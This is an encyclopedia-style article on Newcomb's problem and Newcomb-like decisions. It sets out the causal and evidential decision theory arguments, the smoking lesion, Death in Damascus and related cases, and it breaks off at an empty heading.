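# Newcomb-like problems and non-causal bargaining

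## Newcomb's problem and the two arguments about it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. In Newcomb's problem, one of its best-known thought experiments, a reliable predictor has already either put a large sum of money in a box or left it empty, depending on what it expected you to do. You must decide whether to take only that box or a second, smaller prize as well. Your choice is strong evidence about what is in the box, but it cannot change the contents. Philosophers have argued about the right choice since 1969, largely because it bears on whether a rational agent should give weight to a link between a choice and an outcome when the choice does not cause the outcome. The same question arises when two people who reason alike must each decide whether to cooperate, and some theorists have extended it to bargaining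 between parties who can neither contact nor affect each other.

### The set-up

You face two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and you keep whatever is in the boxes you take. Earlier, a predictor examined you and forecast your choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. If it forecast two-boxing, it left that box empty. You know all of this, and that the predictor's forecasts about other people have usually been right.

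Much of the early argument arose because people changed these terms without saying so, so the conditions need to be explicit. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists them. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future, so nothing you do now affects the forecast. The contents of the boxes do not change once the predictor has filled them. You then have ample time to think, and you are free to drop any view you held before. You care only about how much money you get, and you will play only once, so you gain nothing by building a reputation as a one-boxer.

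Neal adds the condition that nothing you know about yourself should make you think the predictor is more or less likely to be right about you. If the predictor based its prediction only on age, and you knew how, you could work out the prediction from your own age, and you would learn nothing more about the box from your choice.

### Where the problem came from

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, came up with the problem in 1960 but never published it (Wolpert and Benford 2010). The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal. Nozick later called it "the most consequential party I have attended", Slate reported just after his death in 2002. He published the problem in 1969 in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

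Martin Gardner brought Newcomb's problem to a much wider public in his Scientific American column of July 1973. Readers sent more than 650 pages of letters, which Nozick read and replied to in Gardner's March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 correspondents, 89 would have taken one box and 37 would have taken both. Most of the rest thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and five proposed cheating. Neal, writing 57 years after Nozick's essay, still finds no consensus among people who study the problem professionally.

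### The argument for taking one box

There are four possible outcomes:

| | The predictor forecast one-boxing | The predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **You take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Each row is an act, each column is a state of the world that you cannot observe, and each cell is what you get if you take that act in that state. To compare the acts, you need a way to handle your uncertainty about the state.

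Your *credence* in a state is how strongly you believe it holds, expressed as a probability. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing supposing another is true. The probability of state S given act A, written P(S | A), is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For simplicity, we assume that value is proportional to money.

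Now let *r* be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right, given either choice. If you take one box, the probability that the million is there is *r*. If you take both, it is 1 − *r*. So the expected values are:

- One box: *r* × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: (1 − *r*) × $1,001,000 + *r* × $1,000, which simplifies to (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing comes out ahead whenever *r* is above 0.5005.

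| Accuracy of the predictor | Expected value of one box | Expected value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

People often give the argument without arithmetic. Those who take one box nearly always leave with a million, those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, and you can choose which group to join.

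### How good the predictor has to be

Most versions of the problem make the predictor almost infallible, but the argument works even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the threshold in general form as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005. With $900,000 in the clear box it rises to 0.95, so a 90% accurate predictor would pose no dilemma, because taking both boxes would also have the higher expected value. In Lewis's version, the average of two probabilities must exceed the threshold: how likely you think a correct forecast is if you take one box, and how likely you think it is if you take both.

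That average is easy to confuse with a predictor's overall record. Slate points out that one-boxers among Gardner's readers outnumbered two-boxers by about five to two, so anyone could have predicted their choices with better than 70% accuracy by always forecasting one-boxing. But this predictor would put the million in the box for everybody. It would be right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, an average of exactly 50%, and anyone who understood the method would expect $1,000,000 from one box and $1,001,000 from two. A Newcomb predictor has to distinguish one-boxers from two-boxers. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright report a related worry that the philosopher Isaac Levi raised in 1975. "Right 90 percent of the time" could naturally mean that 90% of the people whom the predictor expects to one-box do so. It does not follow that the predictor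 correctly forecasts 90% of one-boxers, which is the figure the calculation needs.

The low threshold also weakens the objection that Newcomb's problem is science fiction. Neal argues that a predictor using present-day methods, and relying only on statistical patterns in how people choose, could be accurate enough for the two arguments to conflict. Nobody is likely to run the experiment with millions in real money, but the obstacles are practical, ethical and financial.

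### The argument for taking both

Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off in each column of the payoff table. You get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. This argument relies on *dominance*, the principle that you should take an option that does better than another whatever the state of the world. It needs no probabilities, so it applies even if the predictor is 99% accurate. In Slate's version, the backs of the boxes are glass and your wife is sitting on the other side of the table. Whatever she sees in the opaque box, she will want you to take both.

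Several of Gardner's readers thought that taking both boxes was an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that people who accept the dominance argument expect to find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000. They think taking both boxes is the right choice anyway, because the box would have been empty whatever they did.

One can also state the argument in terms of expected value. Let *q* be your credence, before you choose, that the million is in the box. If you use the same *q* for both acts, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. The one-box calculation used a different probability for each act. So both sides can say that they are maximizing expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

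### When dominance reasoning is safe

Dominance reasoning can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that she will either pass an exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying would make it more likely. Dominance reasoning therefore requires that the states in the columns be independent of the acts in the rows.

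Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes two kinds of independence. A state is causally independent of an act if the act has no influence on it, and probabilistically independent if supposing that you perform the act leaves your credence in the state unchanged. The student's states are independent in neither sense. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is causally but not probabilistically independent of your choice.

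Schmidtz and Wright show that dominance depends on how the table's columns are defined. They redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither choice dominates, although the boxes are unchanged. The new columns are probabilistically independent of your choice, since a forecast is correct with probability *r* whatever you do. But they are not causally independent of it, because the forecast is already in place and your choice helps determine whether it is correct. The original columns are causally but not probabilistically independent of your choice.

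In his essay, Nozick rejected the rule that dominance applies only where states are probabilistically independent of acts, because of cases like the following. A man knows that his father was either S, who died of a painful hereditary disease, or T, who did not carry the gene for it. According to a well-confirmed theory, anyone who inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he reasons that choosing it would be evidence that S was his father, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it.

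Nozick didn't think this settled Newcomb's problem. He wrote that anyone who offers a clear case as a parallel to a difficult one must also explain why the difficult case is less clear, and that the explanation must not give a reason for answering the two differently. He applied the same standard to one-boxers, including a reader who had said the problem was equivalent to one in which you choose first, while the predictor watches.

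### What makes a problem Newcomb-like

Lewis simplified Newcomb's problem by removing the boxes and the predictor, neither of which is essential. In his version, you can take or leave a thousand dollars. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it. That depends on a process whose result could support a prediction of your choice. The process may run before, during or after your choice, and nobody has to use it to make a prediction.

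More generally, a *Newcomb-like problem* is a decision in which your choice is linked to something that matters to you but that the choice does not cause. Some authors use the term more narrowly. Neal, for example, counts a case only if one-box and two-box reasoning recommend different acts. Lewis was willing to include cases where the link is too weak to produce disagreement, although he granted that nothing is then at stake.

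A choice can be linked to an outcome in several ways. The ordinary link is causal, as when studying makes a student more likely to pass. If all such links were causal, there would be no Newcomb-like problems.

In a standard example of correlation without causation, a genetic lesion makes people more prone to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer. Smokers then get cancer more often even if smoking is harmless. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the association between smoking and wellbeing as the difference in average utility between people who in fact smoke and people who don't. The causal effect is the difference in average utility between two hypothetical situations, one in which an outside intervention makes everyone smoke and one in which it makes everyone abstain. The lesion can make the association large even when the effect is zero.

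Shared reasoning can also link your choice to another part of the world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats agents as parts of the world they reason about, describes Newcomb-like problems as cases in which some other part of the environment behaves like you, such as a very similar agent or a good enough simulation. Simulation was already Lewis's leading example of a predictive process, in which someone builds a replica of you, puts it in a replica of your situation and watches what it does. The replica can also be another person, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two agents who reason alike must each choose whether to cooperate but can't communicate. A replica weighs up the considerations and reaches its decision by the same steps as you, unlike a lesion, which may push you towards a choice but does no reasoning. It is disputed whether this is a separate kind of dependence or just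 a strong correlation with an unusual source.

Newcomb's original story doesn't specify which of these non-causal links connects your choice to the prediction. The link is a correlation if the predictor relies on statistics about people like you, or shared reasoning if it simulates your thinking. Both kinds of predictor give the same payoff table and, at any given accuracy, the same expected values, but Neal argues that only simulation could make a predictor nearly perfect.

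### Four views

Causal decision theorists hold that you should choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, which here means taking both boxes. Evidential decision theorists hold that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility supposing you learn that you have done it, which means taking one box. Functional decision theory, which grew out of the proposal in Yudkowsky (2010), *Timeless Decision Theory*, also favours one box. Its principle is that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that anything runs or models it. Updateless decision theorists hold that you should follow the policy that looked best before you had any evidence, where a policy is a rule assigning an action to every observation you might make. If you started out expecting a reliable predictor, that policy includes taking one box.

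## The causal view: take both boxes

An act can be good because it brings about something you want, or only because it is a sign that you will get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these efficacy and auspiciousness. They usually go together. For example, studying helps a student pass and is also a sign that she will. But in Newcomb's problem, taking one box is a sign that you are about to get a million dollars and doesn't cause the money to be there. Causal decision theorists hold that only efficacy should count. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis objected that the older theory, which made no mention of causes, "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". He meant that it favours acts that bring good news about things you can't control.

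### Three formulas for the same idea

Causal decision theory (CDT) needs a probability that reflects what an act would bring about, not what it indicates. Robert Stalnaker suggested one in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed it. When you weigh up a major decision, they argued, you should ask of each act what would happen if you did it. The answer is a *counterfactual*, a statement of the form "if I were to do A, then S would hold", which philosophers write as A □→ S. The expected utility of an act is then

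U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A and S)

where u is the value of an outcome and Σ means adding up over all the possible states S. The one-box calculation has the same shape, but it uses the conditional probability P(S | A) where this formula has the probability of a counterfactual.

The case for taking both boxes depends on how you read the counterfactual. People sometimes reason backwards from a supposition, as in "if I had got up at 6am, I would have gone to bed at 10pm". A one-boxer could similarly say that if you were to take both boxes, the predictor would have predicted it and left the opaque box empty. Gibbard and Harper exclude this reading by holding the past fixed and asking only what would follow from the act. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English conditionals work this way but accepts that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that theirs do.

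Counterfactuals cause trouble when chance is involved. If you never toss a coin, there may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads, and the probabilities in the formula may then fail to add up to one. Lewis avoided this by building causation into the states. A *dependency hypothesis*, K, is a maximally specific proposition about how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You may not know which dependency hypothesis is true, but your present act has no influence on the matter. Lewis's formula is

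U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K and A)

The credences here are unconditional, so they are the same for every act. Lewis called this essential. Using P(K | A) instead would restore the theory he was rejecting, which counts the good news that an act brings.

A more recent version uses the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, explain how it works, although they reject CDT themselves. To evaluate an act, you set the variable for your act by hand, update everything downstream of it, and leave everything else as it was:

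U(A) = Σ P(S | do(Act = A)) × u(A and S)

In a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from your character to the forecast and another from your character to your choice. If we set your choice directly, we remove the second arrow, so the probability of each forecast stays the same.

Brad Armendt, who gave CDT a formal foundation, counted four versions of it and called them "in spirit very much alike", though he thought the differences mattered philosophically. All four recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

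### Why you don't need to know what is in the box

Only two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. Either the opaque box holds a million dollars whatever you do, or it is empty whatever you do. Let *q* be your credence that it is full. Under Lewis's formula, *q* is the same for both acts, so two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, as in the dominance argument. This difference doesn't depend on *q*, so a causalist can recommend two-boxing without any opinion about the predictor.

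It doesn't matter if *q* changes while you think. As you lean towards taking both boxes, you get evidence that the predictor expected this, and by the end you may be almost sure that the opaque box is empty. Two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. Causalists say this holds even if the predictor is certain to be right. A one-boxer is then sure to get $1,000,000, but would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

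Causalists can also agree that you should turn yourself into a one-boxer if you get the chance before the predictor examines you. Changing your character then is a different act from one-boxing, and it affects what goes into the box. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, it is too late to change what they contain. This point is part of the causalists' answer to the complaint that two-boxers end up poor.

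### The smoking lesion

Causalists' favourite analogy is the smoking lesion, a hypothetical case in which a lesion causes both cancer and the wish to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. The question is whether Susan, who believes all this and would enjoy smoking, should smoke.

Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to her and cancer is worth −100, and that 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. If she uses those percentages as conditional probabilities, smoking has an expected value of 1 − 80 = −79 and refraining has an expected value of −10, so she should refrain. But refraining does not remove the lesion. If *c* is her credence that she will get cancer, CDT values smoking at 1 − 100*c* and refraining at −100*c*. The value of smoking is higher by 1 whatever *c* is, just as the value of two-boxing is higher by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

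Neal knows of nobody who thinks that Susan should refrain from smoking. Causalists think one-boxers make the same mistake she would make by refraining, because they give up $1,000 to receive good news. Most evidentialists agree that Susan should smoke but deny that the analogy holds. Their argument, known as the tickle defence, is that Susan can feel her craving, which already gives her any evidence about the lesion that her choice could provide.

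Neal replies with a version of the example in which everyone wants to smoke equally and knows about the lesion, so there is no special craving to notice. The lesion instead makes people more likely to reason as causalists, who smoke, and less likely to reason as evidentialists, who refrain.

Two defenders of evidential reasoning had already argued that a lesion could not work in this way. Arif Ahmed objects that the lesion would have to promote smoking even among people who had never heard of it, and for them the two ways of reasoning give the same advice. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. Ellery Eells argued that a lesion could not affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal points out that people who are trying hard to be rational have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades. He thinks you should still smoke in the revised case, because refraining still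 has no effect on the lesion. But he allows that an evidentialist might disagree, so this version lacks the near-universal agreement that makes the original useful to causalists.

### A predictor that someone could build

Neal's paper, published in August 2026, tries to extend the verdict about smoking to Newcomb's problem. Nozick thought the predictor had to be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if it were right only 60% of the time. Neal thinks many people would still take only one, so he works out in detail how ordinary statistics could produce a predictor that is merely good.

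In one of Neal's examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% of people one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that always forecasts the more common choice in a person's group will be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. It is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. In another example, with three groups, the best accuracy is 70.7%. Both accuracies are far above the 50.05% at which the two arguments start to conflict.

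The predictor would need to know how people in each group really choose, and their answers to a hypothetical question might not be a good guide. Neal suggests deceiving a sample of people into thinking they face a real Newcomb problem. The organizers would announce an accuracy, see how people chose, and adjust the announced figure until it matched the accuracy they could achieve.

A little evidence suggests that it might work. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after a series of other games. They found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule to fit the same 40 people.

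The harder task is to make sure the accuracy applies to you, given everything you know about yourself. The announced accuracy can be the right figure to use if the groups depend on something like brain volume or a gene variant, because you won't know which group you are in. It may be wrong for you if you know your group and have firm views about how its members choose. In Neal's most extreme example, the announced accuracy is 70%, but someone in the smaller group who takes both boxes should think the predictor has only a 28.7% chance of being right. Neal thinks such private knowledge is the biggest threat to a realistic Newcomb problem, but he also thinks a careful organizer could limit it.

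### The impersonal problem

Neal argues that you should take both boxes from such a predictor, using a simpler case he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. In this case, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone. If most people in the population would take one box, it puts a million dollars in every opaque box, and otherwise it leaves them all empty.

Imagine that the population is the adults of Toronto, and you know that 80% of them would make the same choice but not which choice it is. You start out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and you regard yourself as a typical Torontonian. If you take one box, you should be 80% confident that most people do, and therefore that the box is full:

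(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

If you take both boxes, you should be 80% confident that the opaque box is empty. So the calculation that favours one-boxing in the standard problem also favours it here. Yet everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer.

Neal asks what could explain the link between your choice and other people's. Perhaps you have read the same books, or share genes, or the Toronto climate affects how people think. He argues that if you knew which explanation was right, you would see that you should take both boxes, just as you see that Susan should smoke. Since this is true of every possible explanation, he concludes that you should take both boxes even if you don't know which is right. The standard problem adds more groups and more possible explanations, but he thinks the same reasoning applies.

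Neal finds a similar structure in large elections. A conscientious voter who cares only about her own interests supports the liberal candidate, although most conscientious people support the conservative. Her decision to vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, which is bad news for her candidate. An evidentialist would count this as a reason to stay at home, which he finds bizarre. A causalist would consider only the time and effort of voting and the tiny chance of changing the result.

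A one-boxer can reject the step from known causes to unknown ones. John Pollock, another two-boxer whom Neal discusses, imagined that the predictor relies on a gene and that you can pay $500 to find out which variant you have. Pollock argued that you would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so you should take both now and save the $500. Ahmed replied that you face a different problem once you have the result. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box only until then, so it can be rational to take one box before the test and two after it. Ahmed said that assuming otherwise means assuming that evidence without causal influence doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute. His reply seems logically right. Neal's examples may well change some people's minds about that assumption, but they don't prove it.

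### When the predictor simulates you

Neal reaches the opposite verdict about a predictor that is almost never wrong. Your choice might depend on whether you recall a particular memory or whether your pencil breaks mid-calculation, and statistics about groups can't capture such things. He concludes that accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of your thoughts and the room you are in.

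He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation would then be conscious, and its thoughts would be just like yours. While deciding, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation.

This changes the causal calculation. If you are the real person, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the real person's box. With a credence of one half in each, and assuming that you want the real person to get the money, the advantage of one-boxing is

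½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

So a causalist should take one box, and this figure does not depend on how accurate the simulation is. The evidential calculation also favours one box, by $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy.

Neal also considers a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority. The best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98% and otherwise take both, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal uses this small gain to argue that the real person and the simulations are not a single agent who must always make the same choice.

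If he is right, the most persuasive cases for one-boxing are no longer a problem for CDT. People find one-boxing most appealing when the predictor is almost perfect, and causalists would also take one box in those cases.

A one-boxer who rejects functionalism can resist this by saying that the simulation has no experiences, so you know that you are not it. Even if the simulation is conscious, it might care only about itself, and then CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in a being that had your thoughts and was never sure it wasn't you. He concedes that the case may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, since you can no longer be sure that the predictor filled the boxes before you chose.

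The weakest premise is probably that only a conscious simulation could predict your choice almost perfectly. A predictor might work out the result of your reasoning without reproducing your experience of it, much as you can sometimes tell what a program will output without running it. Neal says it is hard to know whether this is possible. If it is, CDT still recommends taking both boxes from a nearly perfect predictor, and he has not removed the strongest case against CDT.

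### Choices that count against themselves

Deciding to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem never gives a causalist a reason to switch, but in some other problems, deciding on an option does. Gibbard and Harper told the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where he finds Death waiting.

In Soares and Levinstein's version, you can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. You value your life at $1,000, and you die if you and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Death predicted your choice yesterday, is never wrong, and can't change plans now. Your credence *s* that you will stay is therefore also your credence that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth $1,000 × (1 − *s*), and fleeing is worth $1,000 × *s* − $1.

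| Your credence that you will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $899 |
| 50.05% | $499.50 | $499.50 |
| 10% | $900 | $99 |

Whether you expect to stay or flee, you should do the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) complain in *Functional Decision Theory* that a causalist in this position acts as if Death can foresee everything except the decision the causalist is about to make.

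In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a case in which one of the options is safe. Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it would not make him one, so a causalist evaluates pressing using Paul's present credence, *p*, that he is already one. Suppose he values surviving in a world without psychopaths at 10, dying at −100, and leaving things as they are at 0. Then pressing is worth 10 − 110*p*. If *p* is 1%, pressing is worth 8.9, so according to CDT he should press. But once he decides to press, he has strong evidence that he is a psychopath and is about to kill himself. Egan concluded that pressing is irrational and that CDT is therefore wrong.

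### Deliberating until your credences settle

The main causalist reply is that Paul has stopped deliberating too soon. Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) both rely on a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed in 1990. In this model, working out that an option looks better makes you more likely to choose it, and you should take that into account as evidence. So you update your credences, recalculate the values of the options, and repeat until neither changes.

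In Death in Damascus, fleeing looks better to someone who starts out 90% confident that she will stay. This makes her more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo, so fleeing becomes less attractive. If she adjusts gradually, she ends up 50.05% confident that she will stay, and the two options look equally good. With the values above, Paul reaches the same kind of balance when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, or about 9%, so CDT no longer simply recommends pressing.

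The theory now gives much less guidance about what to do. Joyce holds that at this point you may choose either option. Arntzenius holds that CDT determines only what you should believe about your choice, not which act is rational. So the theory still doesn't yield Egan's verdict that Paul should leave the button alone, and on Joyce's view he may press it. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) finds a similar contrast in a model of this kind, where deliberation always leads to the same conclusion in Newcomb's problem but not in Death in Damascus.

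The agent's final credences are also hard to reconcile with what she knows about Death. Soares and Levinstein suppose that she decides by flipping a mental coin weighted to match them. She stays slightly more than half the time, but Death foresees how the coin will land, so she always dies. Yet she values each option at $499.50, as if she had about an even chance of surviving.

Soares and Levinstein argue the point further with a case from Ahmed, in which the agent can also pay for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. The coin would give her an even chance of survival. It is worth $499.50 before the fee, allowing for the $1 she would spend on fleeing half the time. A causalist thinks she already has options worth that much, so she won't pay anything for the coin. This is a serious problem for the causal view, because the coin is the only thing that could save her.

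Neal offers a partial defence of CDT in such cases. He imagines someone whose tentative choice appears on a display, with a button to change it and a timer that will stop at an unknown moment. If each choice makes the other look better, the person will keep pressing the button, so the final choice will be effectively random. Many of these puzzles forbid you to randomize, which Neal argues amounts to forbidding you to use CDT. He also argues that a predictor without a detailed simulation could not foresee when the timer would stop. This suggests that some of the puzzles could not happen in real life. The defence is weaker against Death, who is stipulated to foresee everything.

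Others question how much Egan's case adds. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute CDT, Egan's button case doesn't either. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan judges the act using a description of the situation that is inconsistent with the causalist's. But it accepts that CDT can recommend acts that look like mistakes as soon as you decide on them.

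Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, goes further by revising the theory. He agrees with evidentialists that we should manage the news, but thinks they manage the wrong news. On his view, you should avoid acts that are evidence that they would themselves make things worse, and ignore any evidence they provide about circumstances they don't affect. Paul should leave the button alone, because pressing it is evidence that pressing it will kill him. You should still take both boxes, because one-boxing is good news only about what the predictor has already done. In Death in Damascus, though, staying is evidence that staying will get you killed, and the same is true of fleeing.

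## The evidential view: take one box

Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how glad you would be to learn that you were going to do it. They therefore count good news about things the act doesn't affect, which causalists disregard. If you learned that you were about to take one box, you would expect to be rich, but if you learned that you were about to take both, you would expect to leave with $1,000. So on this view you should take one box, even though doing so doesn't change what is in it.

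### A rule without causes

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory (EDT) in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). He treated acts as propositions, like anything else that you can believe or hope to be true. The value of an act is its expected utility, calculated with the probability of each state given that act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

This is the formula behind the one-box calculation.

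The formula has no causal term, and everyday decisions don't require one. A student can use it to decide to study for her exam without asking why studying and passing go together. Some evidentialists apply the same rule to agents who are too far apart to communicate but whose choices are evidence about each other.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, show exactly where the rule departs from causal decision theory (CDT). They divide each state of the world into the facts that your act influences, C, and the facts that it doesn't, K. The two formulas are then

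EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × Σ P(C | K and A) × u(K, C and A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K and A) × u(K, C and A)

where the outer sum runs over K and the inner one over C. They differ in one term. EDT lets your act change your credence in facts it doesn't influence, and CDT doesn't. A causalist therefore has to know which facts belong in K, while an evidentialist can treat all facts alike.

EDT also gives the same answer however you divide up the states. If the columns of the payoff table are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken", two-boxing is worth *r* × $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,001,000, where *r* is the predictor's accuracy. The original columns give the same figure. Lewis's causal formula works only if the states are dependency hypotheses, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later versions of CDT that remove this restriction.

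### Ahmed's defence

Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) argues that causal knowledge has no special role in making decisions. Its preface opens with "Causality is a pointless superstition." Since EDT works without causes, Ahmed thinks it is up to causalists to show that adding them leads to better choices.

Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that CDT doesn't require belief in any special causal relation. A causalist can ask what would be true if you chose each option. Ahmed also objects that CDT is harder to apply, because it needs very detailed hypotheses about the world. Schwarz calls this a tie. EDT looks easier because Ahmed starts from an agent who already ranks propositions by how welcome they would be as news. If we started from an agent who ranked them by how good it would be if they were true, CDT would be easier. But Schwarz agrees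 that EDT is conceptually simpler, and that this counts in its favour.

Simplicity matters little if the theory gives bad advice, so Ahmed argues mostly from cases. In one, Betting on the Past, Alice must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. She is highly confident that her choice is free but also determined by the past.

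| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Alice can't change the past, and Bet 1 is better by $9 in both columns, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, P is almost certainly false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is almost certainly true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends Bet 2, and Ahmed thinks most people will agree. He concludes that dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are evidentially independent of the acts.

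Weirich's (2015) review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which shares the book's title, gives the causalist's answer. When Alice takes Bet 1 and loses $1, she can truly say that she would have lost $10 on Bet 2. This is consistent with what causalists say about Newcomb's problem. But they must then advise Alice to take a bet she expects to lose when she could take one she expects to win, and here they have no predictor to blame for the result.

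Ahmed also argues against the claim that one-boxing must be irrational because a one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes. In his Newcomb-Insurance problem, the clear box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

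| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take both, bet that the forecast was right** | $25 | $25 |
| **Take one, bet that the forecast was wrong** | $75 | $75 |

A causalist's first choice makes no causal difference to her winnings from the boxes, so she may take both. If the predictor is accurate enough, she will then bet that it was right, and she gets $25 when she could have had $75 for certain. If it is irrational to do something when you know you would have done better otherwise, this sequence of choices is irrational.

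Weirich replies that the principle holds for single choices but not for sequences. You control each choice directly when you make it, but you can't make the whole sequence at once. This distinction is reasonable, and it blocks the argument. But causalists then can't rely solely on the thought that you "could have done better". They must also explain why that thought matters only within a single choice.

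### What a two-boxer is trying to achieve

*Two-boxing is irrational* asks what aim could justify taking both boxes. Suppose you have decided to take both and so expect the opaque box to be empty. Your aim can't be to get as much money as possible, because you have thought all along that people who take one box very probably get more. It can't be to get at least $1,000, because taking one box would very probably achieve that too. The only aim left is to get more than you *would* get if you took one box.

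According to the article, an aim of this kind can justify an act only if, together with your beliefs, it leads to another aim that you can state without a "would". The article's example is a businessman who always wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly with some effort, or $3 million dishonestly. He thinks his rival would have made $1 million, so he has the plain aim of making more than $1 million. That gives him a reason to reject the $900,000 deal, but no reason to prefer $3 million to $2 million.

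The two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty, so he takes both boxes to get more than nothing. But he can't deny that taking one box would probably achieve this aim too, since his evidence has always linked one-boxing with a million dollars. The one-boxer doesn't have this difficulty, because she aims to get a million dollars and expects to succeed.

Causalists can reject the principle, since they think choosing well means comparing what you will get with what you would get otherwise. The article also concedes in a note that someone who is sure the box is empty must believe he will get $0 if he takes only that box. This seems to grant most of the two-boxer's argument, since he wants the $1,000 in front of him and thinks that taking only the other box would leave him with nothing.

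### Managing the news

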